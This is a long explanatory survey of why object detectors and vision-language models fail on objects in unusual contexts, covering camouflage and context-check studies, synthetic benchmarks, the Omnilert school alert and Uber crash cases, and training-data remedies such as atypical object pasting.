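The optimised pattern had the lowest score with all three detectors, but the effect was very small. With YOLOv3, the score dropped by 2.7 points, and random patterns produced about half that drop. The remaining 1.3 points amount to fewer than five images out of at most 360, and the paper gives no margin of error.

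The experiment's design is more useful than the size of its effect because only the Toyota's paint changed between versions. Unlike the elephant pasted into a living room, the car covered the same parts of the scene each time, so neither occlusion nor an unusual combination of objects can explain a difference in results.

One likely explanation is the feature interference that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed. Hu and colleagues' heat maps fit this explanation because they show less weight on the unpainted cars and more on the painted one. Non-maximum suppression could also contribute if the pattern shifts or enlarges the Toyota's box so that it suppresses a neighbouring car's box.

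### Checking whether the detections fit together

Context can also help expose an attack. If a detector reports a boat in the middle of a road junction, the mismatch with the other objects suggests that something is wrong. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) built a check of this kind, SCENE-BERT, in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*. It needs only the detector's output, so it works with different detectors without retraining.

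The check divides the image into a grid of three by three cells and turns each detection into a "word" made of its class and cell, such as "bus, centre". The 80 COCO classes and nine cells give 720 possible words. A language model learns from labelled photographs which words tend to appear together. To check a new image, it hides each word in turn and estimates how well that word fits the rest:

consistency of the image = lowest score of any detected object

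Suppose a detector reports a bus, a traffic light and a boat, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01. The image's consistency is 0.01, so the check flags the image if the threshold is above 0.01.

Yin and colleagues tested the check on pixel attacks, not on painted patterns. The table gives the chance that an attacked image has a lower consistency score than an ordinary one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

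| Images and detector | Mislabelled object | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The check was much worse at detecting that an object had been hidden, because the remaining detections usually still fit together. A street with five cars looks as normal as one with six. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL, so losing one object makes less difference. This is a serious weakness against adversarial camouflage, which often aims to make an object disappear. The check would have a better chance of catching the patterns that made Huang and colleagues' detector label a car as a bird.

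Checks that use other information can do better on hidden objects. An earlier method by Yin's group, which uses the detector's internal features and includes the background, scored 0.95 on them in PASCAL. Feature Squeeze, which smooths the image and checks whether the detector's output changes, scored 0.74 on hidden objects in COCO with Faster R-CNN. It may be less useful against a painted pattern, since smoothing Fang and colleagues' images raised AP only from 15.0 to 21.4.

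SCENE-BERT also raised a false alarm on an unaltered photograph of a boat beside a cow. The detector had labelled the boat correctly, but boats and cows rarely or never appeared together in the training data. An attack that makes the detector label a car beside a cow as a boat would produce the same words, and therefore the same score, if the objects were in the same cells. No threshold could then separate the two images, because the list of detections doesn't show whether the boat is real or a mislabelled car.

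Adding boats and cows to the training data would prevent this false alarm, as Yin and colleagues suggest, but the check would then also accept the mislabelled car. Telling the two apart requires evidence about the object itself, such as a second detector's output or a view from another camera.

As with the wildlife camera, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones if attacks were rare. If a system responded to each alarm by discarding the detection that least fit the scene, it would often remove a real object that was just in an unusual place. An attacker who takes context into account can also defeat such a check.

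## Do failures found in synthetic scenes also occur in the real world?

A detector may fail on a synthetic image for reasons other than the strange scene. The generator may have drawn the object so badly that nobody could recognise it, or the label may be wrong, so that a correct output counts as an error. Even a genuine error may occur in a scene that no camera will record.

The last objection is easy to overstate. Some pairs of classes never appear together in COCO's 117,266 labelled training images, but this is weak evidence that they never appear together in the real world. When something is absent from a sample, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its frequency at about 3 divided by the sample size. Such a pair could therefore still appear in up to one in 39,000 similar photographs, and people take far more photographs than that every day. Bad drawings and wrong labels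 are more serious problems, and researchers have checked for them in several ways.

### Whether people recognise the objects

Gairola and colleagues gave volunteers the same task as a model. They showed them 200 scenes from STRANGE-Bench, their generated collection, without any boxes, and asked them to list every kind of object they could identify. Half the scenes showed one object alone against a natural background. The other half added objects that, in most cases, never appear with the main object in COCO's training images. The table shows how often volunteers listed the main object.

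| | Object alone | Never-seen combination |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on COCO | 98.0% | 67.0% |

If the generator had drawn objects badly whenever it placed them among unusual objects, people would have missed them too, but people's scores dropped by only about one scene in 100. The model's drop of 31 points is far too large to be chance, since a score of 67% on 100 scenes has a margin of error of about 9 points.

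The companions probably did not distract the model simply by being there, although the comparison with the first set, which had none, leaves that possible. In the published version of STRANGE-Bench, adding four typical companions lowered DINOv3's F1 only from 91.3 to 88.6, while adding four atypical ones lowered it from 92.0 to 48.0.

The volunteers saw an earlier version of the collection, which had 4,003 scenes. For that version, the researchers rendered each scene once and used only Grounding DINO to look for unwanted objects. They kept about 76% of the renders. The published version had stricter checks, so people would probably do at least as well on it, but the researchers didn't test this.

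In a separate test on the early version, people judged whether 330 scenes looked realistic, whether the main object was identifiable, whether the boxes were right and whether any object lacked a label. They passed 87.1% of the scenes on all four checks, compared with 95.5% of 330 COCO photographs, so the generated scenes had more visible faults. But when the number of companions was the same, the pass rates for typical and atypical scenes differed by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Because the faults were about equally common in both sets, they can't easily explain why a model does much worse on one of them.

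A generator may also leave traces that a network can detect but people don't notice. Both sets come from the same generator, so the traces would have to be stronger in the strange scenes to produce the gap. Nobody has ruled this out, and redrawing the scenes with a smaller generator changed the size of the detectors' gaps.

The listing study compared people with a classifier, not a detector. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 used for DINOv3 makes its drop look steeper than a ranking would. Bomatter and colleagues found that people do worse in odd settings when they see a scene only briefly.

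### Whether real photographs give the same result

Gairola and colleagues ran the same models on real COCO photographs and on generated scenes. The table gives each model's typicality gap, in AP points for the two detectors and F1 points for DINOv3. The synthetic figures are averages over scenes with zero to four companions.

| Model | Real photographs | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, ResNet-50 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
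| Grounding DINO | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on COCO | 5.5 | 22.2 |

All three models did worse when objects had unusual companions, in both real photographs and generated scenes, which is good evidence that the generator did not create the weakness. But the size of the gap differed. Compared with real photographs, the gap in generated scenes was smaller for the detectors and four times as large for DINOv3. DINOv3 had the smallest gap of the three on real photographs and the largest on generated scenes, although this comparison is rough because DINOv3 was scored with a different metric.

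Some of the difference probably comes from how easy the scenes are. The generated scenes are uncluttered and show every object in full. Co-DINO scored 88.2 on the typical ones and 53.2 on typical photographs. The generated scenes also contain stranger combinations, including many that COCO's training images never show. Gairola and colleagues recommend using STRANGE-Bench to supplement natural images.

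A stricter check is whether detectors miss objects in the same individual scenes, synthetic and real. Mütze and colleagues could test this because each of their inpainted objects stood where a real object had been. The correlation between synthetic and real misses per street scene was only 0.44 to 0.61, so the synthetic misses account for about 19% to 37% of the variation in the real ones (the correlation squared).

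Each scene had only one real object, so the count of real objects missed could only be 0 or 1. Such a coarse count can weaken a correlation even when the synthetic test is a good guide. Suppose a detector misses 80% of all objects in half the scenes and 20% in the other half. Even a synthetic test that measured those rates perfectly would correlate at only 0.6 with the result for a single real object. This effect should be smaller in Mütze and colleagues' data, because most scenes had no synthetic misses and a few had almost nothing but misses. The moderate correlation therefore probably reflects differences between the inpainted and the original objects.

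The remaining agreement suggests that both kinds of object are hard to detect in some spots, but it doesn't show that a detector that misses an inpainted flamingo would also miss a real one.

Mütze and colleagues also found that Grounding DINO, prompted with "object", had an AP of 0.55 on the real objects but 0.20 on the synthetic ones, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. They suggested that the inpainted objects might not be realistic enough. But the labelled boxes also fit poorly, which would lower AP, especially at the stricter thresholds. Scoring the detector against new, hand-drawn boxes would show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

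The most convincing test would be to photograph real objects placed where the detector missed the synthetic ones. Mütze and colleagues left this for future work.

They also cite two earlier studies that found a closer match between synthetic and real results. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau et al., 2024) found that segmentation models' scores on synthetic unusual images correlated highly with their scores on real ones. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig et al., 2021) found a strong correlation between synthetic and real test results for cars and pedestrians.

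A high correlation between synthetic and real scores is useful for choosing a model but doesn't give the model's real failure rate. If three models miss 10%, 20% and 30% of objects in synthetic images and 2%, 4% and 6% in real ones, the correlation is perfect, but the synthetic test overstates every failure rate fivefold. The models might also fail on different kinds of scene in the two tests, and a single score per model wouldn't show this.

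Comparing the synthetic images with the original photograph is a weaker check. Zarei and colleagues found that the images that made the detector fail were about as similar to the photograph as the rest, but this is little evidence that they are realistic.

The 76 images compared with the original averaged 0.23 on a common similarity scale where 1 means identical, and all fell between 0.19 and 0.26. They were about equally unlike the original, as one would expect when a program repaints everything except the car.

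The comparison may also have been too small to find a difference, since perhaps only five of the 76 images failed. With groups of 5 and 71, the averages would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to count as significant. A better test of realism would be to ask people to rate the images without knowing which ones had failed, as Gairola and colleagues did with typical and atypical scenes.

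### From misleading images to real ones

Another approach uses synthetic images to find real images that have the same effect. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) used it to find objects that vision-language models report when they aren't there. It always asked "Can you see [the object] in this image?" and counted a "yes" as a failure if the object was absent.

For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. For a hummingbird, one such scene was a garden full of red flowers. An image generator turned each description into a picture, and the program then adjusted the generator's inputs 25 times to reduce this quantity:

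loss = −log(probability of "yes") − log(1 − detector's confidence in the object)

The first term of the loss falls as the vision-language model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The second rises when OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, finds the object, which penalizes the program for drawing it. In one example, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.03 to 0.68 while the detector's confidence stayed at zero, so the loss fell from 3.51 to 0.39. If the program had instead drawn the object, with a "yes" probability of 0.95 and a detector confidence of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.05 + 2.30 = 2.35.

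The search for real images then had three steps:

1. For each of the 50 pictures, the program retrieved the 20 most similar images from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of images from the web. It kept those to which the model answered "yes" and in which the detector's confidence was at most 0.1.
2. For each image that passed, it retrieved 50 more similar ones, removed near-duplicates and applied the same two conditions.
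3. It grouped the remaining images into clusters of similar content.

The second step matters because a model might fail on one odd photograph by accident, but failure on all 50 photographs in a cluster of similar ones points to a systematic error.

Augustin and colleagues also ran the search directly from the written descriptions, without generating any pictures. The table shows how many misleading images each version found.

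| Model | From descriptions | From optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Vicuna version | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, Mistral version | 78,500 | 133,800 |

The searches found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters, although images that turned up in several searches are counted more than once. The optimised pictures led to 1.6 to 2.2 times as many images as the descriptions did. Synthetic images can therefore be a good way to find real failures, including some that nobody would think to look for.

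Many of the errors found from descriptions followed familiar associations. PaliGemma mistakenly detected a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in photographs of bare mountainsides, perhaps because several peaks and ridges are named after the bird. The optimised pictures also led to stranger errors, such as beads labelled as a leopard and baobab trees labelled as a sausage. Some clusters consisted of cartoons or other artwork rather than photographs.

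OWLv2 decided whether an object was absent, so its mistakes could be counted as errors by the model being tested. Augustin and colleagues checked ten of the images found for PaliGemma from optimised pictures for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, such as a flat surface that might be a coffee table. The other 87% were clear errors by PaliGemma. Most of OWLv2's mistakes came from a few classes. For example, it did not count lorries or vans as cars.

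The human labels in POPE were no more reliable than the labels on synthetic or automatically collected images. Augustin and colleagues also checked 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma had apparently reported an absent object. The object was present in 35 of them, and 31 were ambiguous, so only 71 (52%) were clear errors. Wrong labels distort results most when a model makes few errors, because they then make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

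Most of the failures did not occur in stronger models. Qwen2-VL-72B gave the same wrong answer for 18% of the images on average, and Llama 3.2-VL for 11%. Augustin and colleagues then collected 1,341 images that both models got wrong and had two people confirm that the objects were absent. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for about 77% of these images. PaliGemma 2 (3 billion parameters) did so for 41%, although it scored 97% on the equivalent POPE questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

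DASH found these errors on real images, but its counts don't measure how often they occur. The program searched billions of images and kept only those on which a model made an error, so the 221,700 failures could be a tiny share of the collection. DASH also tested whether vision-language models report objects that are absent from an image, which is a different error from a detector missing an object that is present.

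Augustin and colleagues also tried the reverse search, for visible objects that a model reports as absent, but only on a small scale. OWLv2 was less reliable at confirming that an object was present. This kind of search also can't find a camouflaged animal that both the model and the checking detector miss.

### A bag of crisps and a gun alert

Errors by systems in daily use are real-world failures by definition, but they usually become public only when they have serious consequences. Their causes are also harder to establish because there is no control image for comparison.

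On 20 October 2025, software from the US company Omnilert flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A student, Taki Allen, had been eating crisps while waiting with three friends for a lift home after football practice. The software searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. According to Matthews in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), Omnilert's staff review alerts that pass a set threshold before forwarding them to the school.

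Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and, according to Matthews, found that the alert came from a combination of the student's hand movements, the position of the object and the way it reflected light. The software had not simply mistaken a blue bag for a gun. The office also concluded that the alert was not racially biased, as WMAR reported in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

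On that account, context contributed to the error, because the hand and the position made the shiny bag look more like a possible weapon. Confirming this would require a controlled comparison, with the same bag held differently and a different object held the same way. The case shows that false detections happen in real use, but it provides little evidence about objects in strange places, because a student eating crisps outside a school is an ordinary scene.

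The armed response had separate causes. The district's own timeline, in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), runs as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
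| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Reviewers cancelled the false alert within two minutes, but the principal then passed it on, and police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. The inspector general found that the design of the alerts could contribute to such a mistake, because someone who enlarged the image or watched the video on a phone could miss the cancellation. Investigators also found that the school's procedures allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as possible threats.

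The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to Simpson (2026) in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, they allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. They also allege that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. In the complaint, they accuse school officials of using the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as Griffith reported in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026).

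No court has ruled on these allegations. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students want damages and a court order that would stop the schools from using such software until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

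Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a missed gun. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software was running but failed to detect the attacker's handgun. The student also claims that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit the system. These claims are also unproven. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more partly hidden guns would usually also flag more bags.

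### How rare errors add up

The students say in their complaint that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false. Matthews reports the inspector general's narrower findings that Omnilert's reviewers dismissed 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded over two years required a call to the police. At those rates, of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than 4 would require a call to the police.

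Some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were detection errors. The figures also don't show how many real guns the software missed. But, as with the wildlife camera, even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts when the target is rare.

The district connected the software to more than 7,000 cameras. Suppose, as an illustration, that each camera produced only one false alert in 1,000 days:

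7,000 cameras × 1/1,000 false alerts per camera per day = 7 false alerts a day

That makes 2,555 false alerts a year. If two people a year carried a visible gun past a camera and the software caught both, 2 of 2,557 alerts would be correct, or less than 0.1%. If reviewers dismissed 96% of the false alerts, about two a week would still reach the schools. For the district to have only one false alert a year before review, each camera could produce no more than one every 7,000 years.

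If the software examines one frame a second, one false alert per camera in 1,000 days is an error rate of about one in 86 million frames. An ordinary test set can't measure a rate this low. Even though many of the camera's frames are nearly identical, a test with a few thousand images, real or synthetic, would probably contain no such error. Synthetic scenes are more useful for finding which objects and poses cause false alerts than for predicting how many there will be.

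Unusual scenes also become common when there are many cameras. Something that happens in front of one camera once every ten years happens about twice a day across 7,000 cameras.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

False alarms also affect what designers allow a system to do. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the system's decisions in its 2019 report.

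The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The system variously labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, when she was crossing into the car's path. The board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

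Uber's system detected Herzberg but mislabelled her. When it recognised that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds remained. It lost most of that time because Uber's engineers, concerned about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking.

As at Kenwood, the detection error was only part of what went wrong. The board found that the probable cause was the car's human operator failing to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its operators.

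The crash shows that an unusual position can matter in a real system, but the mechanism differs from the one in most of the synthetic tests. The assumption about crossings was built into the software that predicted people's movements, whereas YOLOv8's reported reliance on crossings was learned from its training data. The Uber system also depended heavily on radar and lidar, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a detector that works from photographs.

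Someone wheeling a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road is easy to simulate, and testing that scene could have revealed the design gap before the car went on the road. The test might also have reproduced the changing labels if the simulated radar and lidar signals matched real ones closely enough.

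## What do the failures reveal about training data, and does changing the data help?

A detector that misses an elephant in a living room probably wasn't trained on any images of such a scene. But training data can be inadequate in several ways, and each problem needs a different remedy.

| Gap in the training data | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes never appear together | Toaster and giraffe | Images that combine them |
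| A class nearly always has the same background | Cows on grass | Images of the class in many places |
| A class appears in few poses or positions | Buses upright on a road | Images from other angles and in other positions |
| Every image contains the target | Camouflage photographs, each with a hidden animal | Scenes without a target |

A lack of empty scenes in the training data mainly causes false detections. The other gaps mainly cause missed or mislabelled objects, but a strong link between two classes can also make a model report one when only the other is present.

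Collecting more photographs will not easily supply the missing combinations. COCO's 80 classes make 3,160 pairs and 82,160 groups of three. Gairola and colleagues calculated that if classes occurred independently, 85% of the pairs missing from COCO's training images should have appeared there at least ten times. Most of these pairs are therefore missing because people rarely photograph the two objects together, not because the collection is small. Of the pairs in the study's never-seen test scenes, 36.4% were also absent from 1.7 million Objects365 images.

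### Why a failure does not prove a gap

Some failures have causes that better data would not remove. Suppose a network shrinks a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 500. A cup that was 40 pixels wide is now 10, and more pictures of cups in odd places would not restore the lost detail. The architecture matters too. Non-maximum suppression can discard a correct box, and OpenCLIP's typicality gap narrowed when it used smaller image patches. Another possible cause is the training objective, the quantity that training optimises. If the objective never penalises a box in an empty scene, nothing in training teaches the model to report no object.

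Retraining the detector on changed data and testing it again gives stronger evidence. The researcher keeps the network, resolution and objective the same, and compares the result with a control model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary images. If the new data remove the failure, the architecture did not make the failure inevitable. This doesn't prove that missing data caused it, since extra examples can compensate for some other weakness. The test images should be made differently from the added training images, because the model may have adapted only to the style of the added ones.

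### Familiar animals at unfamiliar sites

Wildlife cameras provided an early example of backgrounds tied to a class. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an animal classifier on photographs from some camera sites, then tested it on photographs taken at the same sites on other days and at new sites.

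| Input to the classifier | Errors at familiar sites | Errors at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19% | 41% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping removed more than half of the errors, but the classifier still made more than twice as many at new sites as at familiar ones. The background outside the crop can't explain the remaining difference. Sites also vary in camera angle, lighting, distance and mix of species, and a crop still includes a little background.

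The way the researchers divided the photographs was essential, because a random split would have put every site in both the training and test sets, and the classifier would have appeared to work well.

### What the captions predict

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, so the captions roughly show which objects appeared together in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) analysed the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Qu and Xie kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times and scored each pair by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the numerator of the NPMI formula. A low PMI, like a low NPMI, means the pair is unusual.

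They selected 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another object, generated a picture of each pair, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the class. The model was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, a correlation that high must describe averages over groups of pictures, and it doesn't mean that PMI predicts almost every answer.

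An image generator may draw unlikely pairs less well, which could produce the same pattern. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted a small picture of a second object at a random place in real ImageNet photographs. The main object stayed the same, and the pasted picture covered at most 10% of the image. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but the accuracy gap was still 10 points.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects. The gap shrank to 1 point on new pasted photographs, but on the generated pictures the link between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. Testing only on pasted photographs would therefore have made the problem look nearly solved. The model may have learned to ignore small pasted pictures without getting better at recognising objects in unusual combinations.

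The associations also affect false detections. LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP, tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the correct answer was.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They had CLIP models match captions with photographs from two standard collections, Flickr-1K and COCO, and separated out the examples whose objects had each appeared in a model's training data but never all together. When the models had ten attempts to find the photograph that fitted a caption, they did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. They did slightly worse when finding a caption for a photograph.

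The best guide to success was how often each object had appeared in the training data, averaged as follows:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object appeared in 100 training images and another in 10,000, this average is 1,000, while the ordinary average is 5,050. One rare object therefore lowers the predicted score considerably. Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them, and recommended balancing the number of examples of each object.

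Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. A photograph of a dog, a sofa, a lamp and a guitar can count as a new combination even if every pair of those objects appeared in training. The photographs also came from ordinary collections, so few would contain pairs as odd as those Qu and Xie generated. A model that recognises only the guitar may still rank the right photograph in its top ten. CLIP can evidently recognise objects in new combinations, but it loses some accuracy when the combination is unlikely.

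### Pasting in unlikely companions

Gairola and colleagues tried to fill the gap in combinations by pasting objects into training images. Existing methods do this without considering what is already in the picture. Copy-Paste takes real objects from another training photograph, while X-Paste uses a stock of real and generated cut-outs. Their own rule, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), favours objects that rarely appear with the largest object in the image, which it calls the anchor:

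P(j | a) ∝ π(j) × exp(β × A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

P(j | a) is the probability of pasting class j into an image whose anchor is a, and π(j) gives every class the same starting weight. The score A measures how atypical the pair is, from 0 for classes that always occur together to 1 for classes that never do. The setting β controls how strongly the rule favours unusual pairs. When β is 0, all classes are equally likely. Gairola and colleagues set it to 3.5.

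Take the toaster from the earlier invented collection, with only three classes to choose from:

| Class to paste | NPMI with toaster | A | exp(3.5 × A) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Car | −0.23 | 0.615 | 8.6 | 19% |
| Giraffe | Never together | 1 | 33.1 | 74% |

The rule would paste a giraffe almost 12 times as often as a microwave.

They applied AAS late in training. For the detector Co-DINO, they started from a paste-trained model saved after 8 of its 13 passes through the data. They finished training it on COCO plus 7,805 generated scenes with unlikely combinations, using AAS to paste more objects into the generated scenes. They then averaged the resulting weights with those of the original paste-trained model. The table gives the AP of Co-DINO with the ResNet-50 backbone.

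| Training | Real photographs, typical | Real photographs, atypical | Gap | Generated, never-seen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.2 | 44.0 | 9.2 | 83.3 |
| Copy-Paste | 53.2 | 44.2 | 9.0 | 87.5 |
| Copy-Paste and AAS | 54.0 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 90.1 |
| X-Paste | 52.0 | 43.0 | 9.0 | 90.4 |
| X-Paste and AAS | 52.1 | 43.3 | 8.8 | 92.1 |

X-Paste and AAS together raised AP on never-seen combinations by 8.8 points, from 83.3 to 92.1. X-Paste alone accounts for 7.1 of those points. It chooses every class with equal probability, so it already places many objects in unusual combinations, although Gairola and colleagues argue that ordinary pasting preserves the usual ones. The other 1.7 points came from the combined effect of the sampling rule, the generated scenes and weight averaging, so they can't all be attributed to the sampling rule.

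On real photographs, the gap narrowed only from 9.2 to 8.8 points. AP on the atypical photographs fell from 44.0 to 43.3, and the gap narrowed because AP on the typical ones fell further. Copy-Paste with AAS did better, gaining 1.5 points on atypical photographs and 0.8 on typical ones.

### Why real photographs changed so little

The added scenes came from the same generator as the benchmark but included none of the benchmark's images. X-Paste's generated cut-outs also came from the Stable Diffusion 3.5 family. A detector could therefore score higher on the benchmark partly by adapting to how these generators draw objects, which would not help with photographs.

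Gairola and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The added scenes contained only 40 of the 80 classes, so the researchers retested the detector on benchmark scenes made up entirely of the other 40. AAS still raised X-Paste's AP on never-seen combinations from 89.7 to 92.7. The researchers also redrew some scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and in a smaller training run, AAS raised AP on the redrawn scenes from 88.0 to 89.2.

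These checks show that the detector did not just learn the particular classes in the added scenes. They are weaker evidence that it did not just learn the scenes' visual style, because the scenes with other classes have the same style, and the Medium version is closely related to the original generator and was given the same captions. Scenes from an unrelated generator would be a better test, and photographs of real objects in staged combinations would be better still.

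The sampling formula may also favour the wrong pairs for this purpose. It gives the most weight to pairs that never occur in COCO's training images, like the toaster and the giraffe, while the atypical photographs contain pairs that are rare but do occur, like the toaster and the car. Those photographs may also be harder because of crowding or small objects, and adding unusual companions to the training images would not help with either. There are only 389 of these photographs, so a change of 0.4 points is too small to interpret.

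DINOv3, the image classifier, improved more. Ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 22.2 points on the generated scenes, and X-Paste removed it with or without AAS. X-Paste with AAS also narrowed the gap on real COCO photographs from 5.5 to 3.9 points and raised the score on the atypical ones from 74.3 to 76.8. On Objects365, the atypical score hardly changed, from 32.2 to 32.3.

The same networks did far better on generated scenes after training on more varied ones, so combinations missing from the training data explain much of the failure on those scenes. The results don't show that missing combinations explain most of the gap on real photographs.

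The effect of new data also depends on when in training they are added. When Gairola and colleagues froze DINOv3's pretrained network and trained only a final layer on pasted images, the gap on generated scenes fell from 23.9 to 6.0 points. The model's F1 score on the never-seen test was only 70.1%, compared with 96.1% when the whole network was fine-tuned. The frozen features may already contain associations from the 1.7 billion pretraining images, and a new final layer can't fully undo them.

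### Unusual positions and appearances

Models might also rely on how two objects are usually arranged, such as a rider above a horse. To test this, Gairola and colleagues measured the direction from one object to the other in COCO photographs and sorted the directions into eight sectors. They then calculated how varied each pair's arrangement was:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 8

Here pᵢ is the share of photographs in sector i. If the rider is always above the horse, H is 0. If half the photographs have one object above the other and half have it to the left, H is log 2 / log 8, or 0.33. If the photographs are spread evenly over all eight sectors, H is 1.

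The generated scenes don't follow these usual arrangements, so a model that relied on them should do worst on pairs with a low H. But DINOv3 recognised the main object more often for the third of pairs with the lowest H (81.0% of scenes) than for the third with the highest (71.4%). The correlation was too weak to rule out chance, and it ran in the opposite direction in an earlier version of the collection. The test covered only 86 pairs and included no pair in both a usual and an unusual arrangement, so it can't rule out an effect of usual arrangements.

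There is better evidence that a wider range of appearances helps. Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, built a generator that changes an object's appearance but keeps its pose. It blends the appearances of several real objects of the same class:

new appearance = α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + … + αₙVₙ

Each V describes the appearance of one real object, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. The method adjusts the weights separately for each part of the object until the detector fails. If every V comes from a real cow, the result should still look like a cow. In one case, YOLOv3 labelled the altered cow a horse with a confidence of 0.85.

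Changing one object per image in this way lowered YOLOv3's AP by more than 20 points. Shetty and colleagues then used such images as training data, so the search for failures also served to choose new training examples. In experiments with three collections, including one of street scenes, the detector improved on ordinary test images and on images from other datasets. But the method leaves the object's pose unchanged, so it would not supply the overturned buses and other strange poses that Alcorn and colleagues tested.

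### Training with the target removed

Most camouflage training leaves out empty scenes, and this is the data gap with the clearest evidence. For CFCamo, Li and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs of hidden animals and copies with the animals removed.

The model first learned the answer format from 500 photographs with an animal and 500 emptied copies. It then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it generates several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score depends on both images in a pair:

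pair reward = D₁ − D₂ + 2 × (N₂ − N₁) + D₁ × N₂

D is 1 if the model draws a box, and N is 1 if it reports no camouflaged object. The subscript 1 refers to the original and 2 to the emptied copy.

| Answer on the original | Answer on the emptied copy | Pair reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box | No object | 4 |
| Box | Box | 0 |
| No object | No object | 0 |
| No object | Box | −3 |

A model gains nothing from this part of the score by always drawing a box or always reporting an empty scene. A separate reward for accurate masks encourages it to put the box in the right place.

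The next table gives pair accuracy in per cent. Li and colleagues trained one version of CFCamo by adjusting all its weights and another by adjusting only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which takes less compute. They also trained a second LoRA version, leaving the emptied copies out of reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Original model | CFCamo, all weights | CFCamo, LoRA | LoRA without emptied copies |
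|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMO | 60.8 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 5.2 |
| CHAMELEON | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 2.6 |
| COD10K | 64.6 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 1.4 |

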